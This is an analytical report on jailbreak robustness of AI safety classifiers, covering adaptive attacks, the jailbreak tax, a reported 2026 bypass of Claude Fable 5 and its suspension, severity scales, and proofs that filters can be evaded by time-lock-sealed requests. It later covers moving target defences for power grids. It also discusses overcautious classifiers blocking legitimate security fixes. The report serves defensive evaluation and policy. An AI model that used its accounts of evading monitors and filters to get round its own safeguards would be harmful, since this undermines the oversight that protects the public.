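Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model for every combination would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where static attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about its top two models.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a study from October 2025, retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack of February 2026 needed only yes-or-no answers, and against one system it took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330.

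A $330 bill is too small to deter attackers. The main obstacle is the 660,000 queries, but only if the provider notices them, which usually requires monitoring across accounts. The result is also a good reason not to treat $14,200 as the price of breaking a well-defended model.

Gleave believed for most of a decade that attackers would keep winning, but he now thinks defenders have the advantage against people who want long, detailed help with something harmful. An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing a few pixels, but to get this kind of help from a language model, the attacker needs the model to understand the harmful aim and work on it for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. This argument is persuasive for a system with several monitors, but weaker for a single classifier and for short answers, which give a monitor little text to check. Gleave is much less optimistic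 about requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses, such as much of cybersecurity.

A provider can run its own adaptive test. The imaginary provider in the threat statement allows its testers 10,000 blocked requests. It should record how many harmful goals they have achieved after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 blocked requests, because a success rate that is still climbing at the end means that a slightly more patient attacker would do better. The testers should attack again after each fix, because checking that it stops last month's jailbreak is only a static test of one attack.

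### Whether a bypass spoils the answer

A jailbreak that uses a complicated disguise gives the model extra work, which makes its answers worse. Researchers call this effect the jailbreak tax, and some developers have hoped it would partly offset what attackers gain from jailbreaks. When Perez and Sharma tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

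The performance that models lose when jailbroken is shrinking, however. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five scientific benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while Claude Opus 4.6, working at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. The jailbreak that combined the most reliable evasion with the least damage reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%.

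Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that need a lot of reasoning than on tasks that mostly need recall, and a preliminary experiment with a longer, multi-step task found a loss of 40%. This effect may therefore still protect against some complex projects, though one early experiment is weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues advise that safety cases should not depend on it. Their advice deserves extra weight because they work at Anthropic, which would benefit if jailbreaks ruined the answers.

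Testers therefore need to check the quality of the answers too. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant but did not directly check whether they were correct.

### How to read a claim of robustness

A reader can judge most published claims by asking a few questions. If the developer can't answer them, the claim is close to worthless, however many attempts the test included.

- Who attacked? Volunteers, paid specialists and automated tools find different things. It also matters whether the testers had attacked the system before. Perez and Sharma thank FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of their classifiers, so Anthropic may have fixed some weaknesses before FAR.AI compiled its leaderboard.
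- What did they know? Apart from their level of access, the main point is whether they designed the attack with this defence in view or brought one that already existed.
- What was the budget? Look for attempts, accounts, hours and money per attacker, as well as the totals. Then check whether the attackers gave up, ran out of budget or were still making progress.
- What counted as success? One vague answer and detailed answers to most of the questions in a domain are very different achievements. The marking also needs an error rate, including how many real successes it missed.
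- Which version did they attack, and how many harmless requests did it refuse at that setting? A developer can make almost any classifier look robust by testing it at a threshold that customers would never tolerate.

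## Setting the filter's boundary back from the point of harm

Testers nearly always find some way past a guardrail classifier, so a developer also has to plan for what an attacker can get after bypassing it. One way is to add a safety margin by making the classifier block some requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets just past the filter boundary then gets help only with those requests.

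Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and serious harm begins at 70. If the classifier blocks from 70 upwards, a disguise that lowers a request's score by 5 points can get some harmful requests through. If it blocks from 40 upwards, the disguise has to lower the score by more than 30 points. Safety filters that allow for estimation error leave a margin in much the same way.

With a classifier, however, nobody can calculate the most that rewording a request can lower its score. A margin therefore catches harmful requests whose wording lowers the score a little, but it may miss those whose wording lowers it a lot. It also blocks every honest request that scores between 40 and 70.

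Cybersecurity has many such users, because attackers and defenders do similar work. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

- Prohibited use includes ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses, and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability.
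- Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find.
- Benign use includes debugging, patching and analysing logs.

Anthropic wants its classifiers to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. The margin lies mostly in low-risk dual use, where Anthropic expects to allow many requests but still blocks a large fraction.

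### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far past the boundary they get. A minor jailbreak gets a request through that is still inside the safety margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous area just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic considers most of these low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can't do much with only one kind of help. Universal jailbreaks are the most serious.

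This is a useful way to decide which reports to deal with first. It is less reassuring when an attacker lacks only one step of an attack, since a narrow jailbreak may supply that step.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said was better than any other model's. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

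Amazon researchers then found their bypass, which got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write one exploit demonstration. Sy and Hudgins, reporting for the US broadcaster PBS, say Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on Friday 12 June. The officials gave Anthropic an ultimatum. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed with a letter just after 5 p.m. the same day. In it, he required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and warned of criminal and civil penalties.

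Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes the case as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

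By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The 99% figure is for one known technique, so it is weak evidence about variations on it. An attacker who keeps trying even that technique may eventually get through. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If Anthropic is right that weaker models already offered the same help, the new classifier removed very little danger and made routine programming more annoying. Its main benefit was probably that the government allowed the model back on the market.

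### What the two sides disagreed about

Government officials were most concerned that the safeguards had failed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an unnamed administration official, who said the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and after the administration had failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Tom's Hardware reported a similar account from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the flaw. IAPP quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

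Anthropic was more concerned with what had got past the filter. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the evening of the order, said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed were minor and already known.

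In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

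Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on severity. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS that many cybersecurity specialists who had seen the Amazon report considered the order an overreaction. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter saying that the order took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. CNAS, writing before the controls ended, treated the severity as unresolved and blamed the lack of any standing process for assessing it.

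The evidence favours Anthropic, though not on every point. Anthropic ran the published comparisons itself, and few details of Amazon's findings were public. The exploit demonstration also counts against Anthropic, which lists exploit development as high-risk, a category Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block completely. In at least one case, then, the technique got past the safety margin. The result may have been harmless because any model could have produced it, but Anthropic exaggerates when it says the technique involved only routine defensive work.

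It was also reasonable for the officials to worry about future attacks. If researchers can get past the safeguards within three days of launch, others may find a more damaging technique. That is a reason for urgent testing, but it doesn't establish that this technique was dangerous.

The agreement that ended the dispute gave the government a larger role. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cites a letter from Lutnick that reportedly says Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

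### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that are only informational, through low, medium and high, to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A finding's level depends on four criteria.

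| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt is enough, or the first or second try works |
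| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | The technique is already public |

An assessor adds up the four scores to get an initial level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors can raise the initial level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique reveals a serious flaw in very widely used software, or if no fix is likely soon.

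Anthropic's main worked example uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have produced a large capability gain, assuming no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find it produces no gain, because every scanner already detects it, so the level falls to CJS-0 even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

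Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two simpler examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a demonstration of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

The Amazon bypass would probably also rate CJS-0 by this method, if Anthropic's comparisons are right. However, the company drafted the scale just after losing its product for 18 days over that bypass. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools still makes sense, because an attacker gains nothing from a difficult route to something freely available.

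It is hard to decide what counts as available. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for a few hundred dollars or less. If the baseline includes what those models can do once jailbroken, every poorly protected model lowers the severity score of jailbreaks on the others. Each developer could then argue that its own failures add no danger because its competitors' models can be jailbroken too. A scale for general use should state whether the baseline includes jailbroken models, and assessors should publish which models they compared.

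### Critics and a later proposal

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave the industry a shared vocabulary, but many organisations then used the score alone to decide which flaws to fix first, even though it doesn't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores.

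Anthropic's scale leaves out similar context. It gives the same score to a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot and the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems, although the second could do much more damage. The company using the model would have to adjust the score itself, and experience with CVSS suggests that most companies won't.

CNAS proposes different criteria: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, and its depth. Depth means whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Depth is a useful addition because a cyberattack usually takes many steps, so a technique that fails after one answer is much less help.

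Another objection is that developers would be grading their own failures. Resilient Cyber proposes that an independent body own the scale and suggests OWASP, a software security non-profit that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but developers do have a conflict of interest when they grade themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want it extended beyond cybersecurity, with an independent expert to hear appeals against a developer's grade.

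In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale would spare governments from translating between each developer's labels, though it would still belong to the companies whose models it rates.

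### Why no filter can promise to stop every jailbreak

No leading developer today could meet a requirement that no jailbreak be possible, though a regulator might impose one to avoid the argument about severity. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested. CNAS reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also reports that the institute got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agent tasks. CNAS doesn't describe the Fable 5 technique as universal, so its report is compatible with Anthropic's claim at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

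A developer can stop every jailbreak by blocking every request, but that would make the product useless. A classifier that lets some requests through learns its boundary from a finite set of examples, so it will misclassify some wordings. A rule that allowed no jailbreaks would also count a trivial bypass the same as a catastrophic one. Developers would then have little reason to make jailbreaks less harmful, and a strong reason not to look for them.

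Mathematical arguments support the same conclusion. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that some models can't be protected by any filter that reads prompts with much less computing power than the model has. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which seal a message cryptographically so that opening it takes a known amount of computation that extra machines can't speed up. The model has enough time to open the message, but the filter doesn't. The filter therefore can't tell a prompt with a harmful request sealed inside from a harmless one, so it has to allow both or block both.

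The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Secure time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers widely believe this but haven't proved it.
- The filter has much less computing power than the model. This is realistic, since Anthropic's 2026 classifiers add less than 1% to the cost of running the model.
- The model opens the sealed message and acts on it. The proof shows that such models exist, which is weaker than showing that every commercial model behaves this way.
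- The filter works from outside the model. A probe that reads the model's activations may detect the request after the model has opened it, so the result doesn't rule out that defence. It doesn't show that the defence works either.

Filtering the model's answers instead of its prompts does not fully avoid the problem, because Ball and colleagues also describe a setting where no efficient output filter can work.

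According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of NIST extended Gödel's incompleteness theorems to guardrails in June 2026 and concluded that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

Neither result shows how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, or how much harm that prompt would do. A filter that forces every attacker to spend a year and a million dollars would stop most of them, even though it is still imperfect in the mathematical sense. The proofs are a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises complete protection, but they don't excuse a model that anyone can jailbreak in an afternoon.

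### The case for asking more of developers

Many developers could do much better than they do now. The UK institute's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that its testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but only ten minutes to get other harmful content. If protection depends mostly on developers' effort, as the institute's speaker argues, a regulator can reasonably ask them to do more.

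A regulator could start with FAR.AI's minimum standard. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it includes only defences that other developers already run in production.

Developers should also make jailbreaks easier to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to do so. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google relies largely on feedback buttons inside its products, which leave no room to explain how a jailbreak works. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason companies make reporting difficult, because their records of a risk could later be used as evidence against them.

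Even the two better companies usually require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements that can keep them silent after the company has fixed the problem. After the export controls, Anthropic opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme doesn't require such an agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies, but it pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic was more open about cybersecurity because it was under pressure, rather than because the risk was greater.

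They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and allow publication after a limited period. The CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has done this for ordinary software since 1988. CNAS would give a similar job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before the government decided how to respond. Under that process, officials in June would have had comparisons with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 that didn't come from Anthropic.

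A clearinghouse still depends on developers to act. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak still works and that Anthropic doesn't answer e-mails. The researcher and collaborators from the Software Engineering Institute's CERT had described several ways around Anthropic's safeguards in July. This is only the researcher's account, and the jailbreak may be minor, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic has judged it minor or missed the message. A deadline for replying with a severity level and a short reason would make that clear without requiring a perfect filter.

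### What the margin costs legitimate users

In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic acknowledged complaints from many users that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. Resilient Cyber's writer ran into these safeguards while looking for recent research on jailbreaks for the article about the severity scale. The classifier blocked the question, and the older model took over.

A more serious complaint comes from a senior product engineer in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). The engineer asked Claude to look for easy security improvements in a product. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. Anthropic offers exemptions to verified security professionals, but the engineer objects to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no assurance of approval.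 The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to confirm the flaw, fix it and check the result.

Fixing a simple vulnerability is on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so blocking the engineer's fix was a false positive, and a better classifier might have allowed it. The engineer also wants to test whether published exploits could work against the product. Anthropic blocks exploit development on purpose, because the request looks the same whether it comes from the product's owner or an attacker. No classifier can distinguish the two by reading the text. Anthropic needs to know who is asking and what they have permission to test, so a faster and less intrusive verification process would help these users more than a better classifier.

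The engineer argues that criminals will use models without safeguards. This is largely right for tasks those models can do, and blocking the same tasks on Fable 5 mainly inconveniences defenders. The argument is weaker for vulnerabilities that only the most capable models can find. Anthropic aims to draw its line there, letting Fable 5 find what other widely available models can find and blocking the rest. But a classifier can't easily tell how hard a vulnerability is to find before the model has found it, which is one reason the margin has to be wide.

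Developers should also move the boundary over time. As freely available models improve, attackers can get more of the blocked help elsewhere, but the margin hinders defenders as much as before. A developer could repeat the comparison with other models every few months and stop blocking tasks for which its own model no longer gives attackers any extra help.

The overall false-positive rate is a poor measure of how often the classifier wrongly blocks security professionals. If they send 1% of all requests and the classifier wrongly blocks a fifth of theirs but nobody else's, the overall rate is only 0.2%. A developer should also measure wrongful blocks among verified security professionals, and check how often the older model completes the task.

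## Randomising grid and control defences

A defender can use moving target defence when the drawbacks of a wider safety margin are too great. It gives a runtime safety layer a small secret that the defender can easily replace, like a cipher's key. The secret may be the current electrical setting of a power line, the current alarm threshold, or a random signal hidden in a machine's commands. The defender can then assume that the attacker knows everything else, and work out how long the secret must stay hidden and what happens if it leaks.

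### Changing the reactance of power lines

False readings pass the grid's bad-data test if they fit the operator's model of the grid. The operator can change the grid so that readings fitted to the old model no longer fit the new one. The usual tool is a D-FACTS device, which sits on a transmission line and raises or lowers its reactance. Operators normally use these devices to steer power between lines. In the linear model, the flow on a line equals the difference in voltage angle between its two ends, divided by the line's reactance.

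Suppose an attacker wants the angle difference across a line to look 0.02 radians larger than it is. With a line reactance of 0.20, the false readings have to raise the flow by 0.02/0.20, or 0.100. (These are the scaled units grid engineers use. On a common scale, 0.100 is 10 MW.) But the operator has changed the reactance to 0.22, so in the model the same angle shift now raises the flow by only 0.02/0.22, or 0.091. The false reading is therefore too high by 0.009.

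A meter with a typical error of 0.005 will often be wrong by that much without any attack. The gap is about 1.8 standard deviations, but a test on this one reading that accepts 1% false alarms triggers only at about 2.6 standard deviations. Random noise would push the false reading past that threshold only about 22% of the time.

| New reactance | Flow change the model expects | Gap, in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm per reading |
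|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.091 | 1.8 | 22% |
| 0.24 | 0.083 | 3.3 | 78% |
| 0.30 | 0.067 | 6.7 | Over 99% |

A small change works better against an attacker who has to keep up the deception. If the estimator runs every five minutes and the noise is independent each time, an hour of false readings gives twelve 22% chances of an alarm, or a 95% chance of at least one. Noise alone would set off an alarm in about 11% of hours, though, so staff couldn't treat a single alarm as proof of an attack.

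This assumes that other readings determine the angle. If the meter on this line were the only one that depended on the angle, the estimator would fit a flow change of 0.100 with an angle shift of 0.022 instead of 0.02, and the residual would be zero. The line therefore has to be part of a loop, so that meters on another route between its two ends determine the angle independently, or a secure phasor measurement unit has to measure the angle.

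### Which lines, how far and how often

Changing the reactance of every line by the same percentage doesn't help. If all reactances rise by 10%, every false angle comes out 10% larger and the readings still agree with each other. The changes have to be uneven and in the right places. False data that shifts the angles at both ends of a line equally doesn't alter the flow on it, so changing that line's reactance won't expose the attack. Placing a few devices in one corner of the grid leaves the reactances elsewhere unchanged.

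Engineers often measure the effect as an angle between the set of readings the old grid would permit and the set the new one permits. If the smallest such angle is zero, at least one false state fits both grids. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, use this measure because it is more reliable than the alternatives when meters are noisy. On a 14-bus test grid with devices on 7 lines, changes with an angle of 0.4 exposed over 99% of the attacks they simulated, but changes with an angle of 0.15 exposed only 9%. On their larger test grids, the smaller angle exposed only 2% and 5%.

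Larger changes cost more because operators normally set reactances to keep generation cheap, and any other setting shifts some production to more expensive plants. In the 14-bus simulation, the larger change raised generation costs by 1.6%.

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, simulated a 118-bus grid with devices on 37 lines, each able to change its line's reactance by up to half, and compared seven ways of choosing the changes. With false alarms held at 5%, detection ranged from 78% to 98.5%. Their own method, a generative model that proposes several plans at once, had the highest detection and the lowest cost, about $1,700 an hour. An established method that weighs detection against cost reached 95.7% detection and cost $5,300 an hour. On a 300-bus grid, their method cost $5,400 an hour.

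At $1,700 an hour, changing reactances continuously for a year would cost about $15 million. On the earlier estimate, covering the same grid with phasor units would be a one-time cost of at most about $6 million. The comparison is rough because test grids use simplified generation costs. Still, it suggests that an operator should work out the cost of secure measurements first, and perhaps keep reactance changes for periods of raised threat or for parts of the grid where new equipment would take years.

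In about 6% of cases, the simulation found no workable power flow after the planned change, so an operator would have to check each plan before applying it. Some devices will also be unavailable because they are in use for their ordinary purpose. When a fifth of them were unavailable, the established method, which produces one plan, had a usable one in about 25% of cases. Having five plans to choose from raised that to about 80%.

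The operator has to change the settings again before the attacker learns them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that puts this interval at some hours, and Xiao and Weng consider hourly changes practical. Changing the settings more often wears out the devices.

### Plans that repeat

A control centre that always picks the best plan for the current conditions will pick nearly the same plan whenever similar conditions return. An attacker who assumes the same method can also calculate that plan. Xiao and Weng tested this with a simulated attacker who trained a model on recorded readings. Detection fell as the attacker gathered more recordings, and it fell fastest against the established method, whose plans hardly varied. When the operator picked at random from five good plans, detection still declined but stayed substantially higher.

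This is the study's most useful result for an operator because it concerns an attacker who adapts. The 98.5% figure applies to one who uses the old model and doesn't notice the change. The simulated attacker pooled all the recordings. Xiao and Weng leave for later work the case of an attacker who recognises when an old setting has come back and reuses what worked then.

This defence depends on keeping the current reactances secret until the next change. The imaginary grid operator's threat statement assumes an attacker with a grid model up to a day old, so hourly changes would make that model wrong. But this attacker can also read every measurement sent to the control centre, and can slowly work out the new reactances from them. An attacker who can read the settings on the devices' own network learns the reactances immediately. The operator should therefore include that network among the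 links it protects, and choose plans with a random number generator that nobody outside the control centre can predict.

### Pools of neural detectors

Some operators may add a neural network to detect false data that the residual test misses. An attacker who knows the network can adjust the false readings until they pass both checks. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this with a pool of ten networks that vote.

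One defence makes ten copies of a trained detector, alters their weights slightly, and retrains each copy on false data of a different size. It also trains some of the copies on readings designed to fool a detector. The copies end up with different filter boundaries, so readings that fool one are less likely to fool most of the others. The operator replaces all ten copies from time to time.

| Defence on the 14-bus grid | Attacks detected | Time to prepare | Rise in generation cost |
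|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of ten, six trained on deceptive readings | 94.2% | 64 minutes | None |
| Large reactance change with the residual test | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| Small reactance change with a pool, one trained on deceptive readings | Over 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

The combination works well because the reactance change makes the attacker's data about the grid wrong, so the pool needs less training. The pool also catches attacks that a small reactance change would miss, so the change doesn't have to be large. The operator plans each change in advance, so it can train the next pool while the current one is running.

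The comparison with ordinary defences is less fair. Chen and colleagues report that four static defences, including two kinds of training on deceptive readings, detected none of the attacks. In those tests the attacker had the latest version of each detector. Against the pool, the attacker had only the original detector that the operator had copied. The results therefore measure the benefit of keeping the pool secret, and don't show how well it would work if it leaked. An attacker with all ten networks could design readings to fool six of them.

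The pool has to stay secret while it is in use, which in this scheme is a matter of hours. An attacker who can't steal it could still learn about it by seeing which false readings raise an alarm, but on a power grid each attempt risks an inspection. The study gives no separate rate for the pool's false alarms, which would add to those from the residual test.

### Shuffling the sensors' names

These results come from simulations. Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026), in *ROAM*, tested a different defence on laboratory hardware, which is closer to a field trial. Their system shuffles the identity labels on phasor measurements instead of changing the power lines. A data concentrator, the computer that collects readings from several phasor units, swaps the labels before sending the readings on. The control centre restores them, either with a shared secret number called a seed or by matching each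 reading to the value it expects. An attacker who tries to alter one substation's reading therefore alters another's, and the false data is no longer consistent.

A learning program decides every few seconds how many labels to shuffle and how to restore them. In simulations on three test grids, the system detected more than 93% of the tampered readings. It detected 92% when the attacker was another learning program with access to the defender's latest settings, but the error in the restored readings rose to as much as 2.6 times its previous level.

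The hardware test simulated the 118-bus grid in real time, with one physical phasor unit and 18 virtual ones. The running detection rate reached 83.2% and was still rising when the session ended, so it may understate the system's eventual performance. But 52 of the 342 attacked batches of readings got through. The drop from simulation to hardware is a reason to discount the 98% and 99% figures for reactance changes, which none of these studies tested on hardware.

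Shuffling only some of the sensors can be worse than shuffling none if the attacker has stolen the seed. On the 14-bus grid, 30.6% of attacks went undetected without shuffling, compared with 46.2% when a fifth of the sensors were shuffled and the seed was compromised. Haider and colleagues explain that the control centre then restores the labels wrongly, which can move false readings back to where the attacker wanted them. Shuffling every sensor reduced the undetected share to 5.5%, even with a compromised seed.

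Restoring some labels without the seed should limit the damage if the seed is stolen, but Haider and colleagues have not yet tested the mixed system in that case. They also assume that an attacker can't match readings to sensors by their values within a single reporting interval, which is at most 33 milliseconds. The control centre's own matching takes 17 to 92 milliseconds. But in the hardware test each shuffle stayed in place for three seconds, so a defender should compare the matching time with that longer period.

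The design also needs an authenticated, encrypted link to carry the seed from the concentrator to the control centre. An operator with such a link could also use it to authenticate the readings, which would stop tampering between those two points without shuffling.

### Why a fixed alarm threshold invites attacks just below it

With a fixed threshold, an attacker knows exactly how much damage will go undetected. Lowering the threshold limits that damage but causes more false alarms. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2024) suggest switching between several thresholds at random. The attacker knows the thresholds and how often the defender uses each, but not which one is active.

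They treat this as a game. The defender pays for false alarms and any undetected damage. The attacker gains from the damage but gets nothing if detected. For example, a hypothetical plant can choose between two thresholds. The strict one costs $60,000 a week in false alarms and limits undetected damage to $20,000. The lenient one costs $10,000 in false alarms but allows $100,000 of damage. The table gives the defender's total cost for each combination.

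| Threshold in use | Attacker stays under the strict threshold | Attacker goes up to the lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | $80,000 | $60,000 (attack detected) |
| Lenient | $30,000 | $110,000 |

If the threshold is always strict, the attacker stays under it and the defender pays $80,000, compared with $110,000 if it is always lenient. The defender can reduce the average cost to $70,000 by using the strict threshold in 80% of weeks, chosen at random, and the lenient one in the rest. A cautious attack always does $20,000 of damage. A bold one does $100,000 but succeeds only in the 20% of weeks when the threshold is lenient, so it also averages $20,000. The attacker therefore gains nothing on average by being bold, and the defender saves on false alarms in the lenient weeks.

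This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. With one type of attacker, the defender can use a short formula to calculate the best probabilities from the damage each threshold allows. With several types, such as attackers with different targets, the defender estimates how likely each one is and solves a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve easily.

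In a simulation of four connected water tanks, Umsonst and colleagues gave the defender six thresholds, whose average time between false alarms ranged from 10 to a million steps. When attacks on each tank were equally likely, the best strategy never used the two strictest thresholds. It used the most lenient threshold half the time and the third strictest a quarter of the time. The occasional strict period was enough to make large attacks too risky to be worthwhile.

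### When random thresholds do not help

Randomising is pointless if false alarms cost too much. Umsonst and colleagues prove that the defender should keep the most lenient threshold if false alarms at the next one down cost more than the lenient threshold's false alarms and expected damage combined. In the invented plant, this would be true if the lenient threshold allowed only $40,000 of damage. Its total cost, including $10,000 in false alarms, would then be $50,000, while false alarms alone would cost $60,000 at the next threshold.

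The expected damage also depends on how likely an attack is. If the chance of an attack in a given week is one in ten, the lenient threshold's $100,000 of damage becomes an expected $10,000, and the defender should not randomise. In this example, randomising becomes worthwhile when the chance of an attack reaches 50%. For a plant that is rarely attacked, randomising would be justified only if the potential damage were much worse, such as an explosion.

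Random thresholds also help only against attacks that exploit the detector's tolerance, so they do not catch false grid readings that agree perfectly with one another.

The active threshold has to stay secret until the next switch. The detector sits outside the control loop, so measurements don't reveal the threshold and switching doesn't affect how well the plant runs. But the alarm log can help reveal it, because thresholds differ in how often they cause false alarms. Anyone who can see the alarms can make a good guess at which threshold is active, then wait for a lenient period. In the invented plant, that attacker would do $100,000 of damage instead of $20,000. Umsonst and colleagues acknowledge that someone who observes the switching pattern before attacking may gain more, and leave that case to future work.

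In a 2021 version of the study, Umsonst and colleagues point out that reconfiguring critical infrastructure is expensive, so operators won't switch often. They suggest that factories that produce in batches switch between them. They also admit that assuming an attacker gains nothing after detection favours the defender. The assumption is reasonable if staff can stop an attack quickly, but not if the attack can wreck a machine in seconds.

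### Physical watermarking

Physical watermarking can expose an attacker who replays old sensor readings, as Stuxnet did. The controller adds a small random signal to each command, and the machine's response to that signal should appear in the readings. Replayed readings contain the response to an earlier signal, so they don't match. A guard could detect looped camera footage in the same way, by flicking the lights at random and checking that the picture changes.

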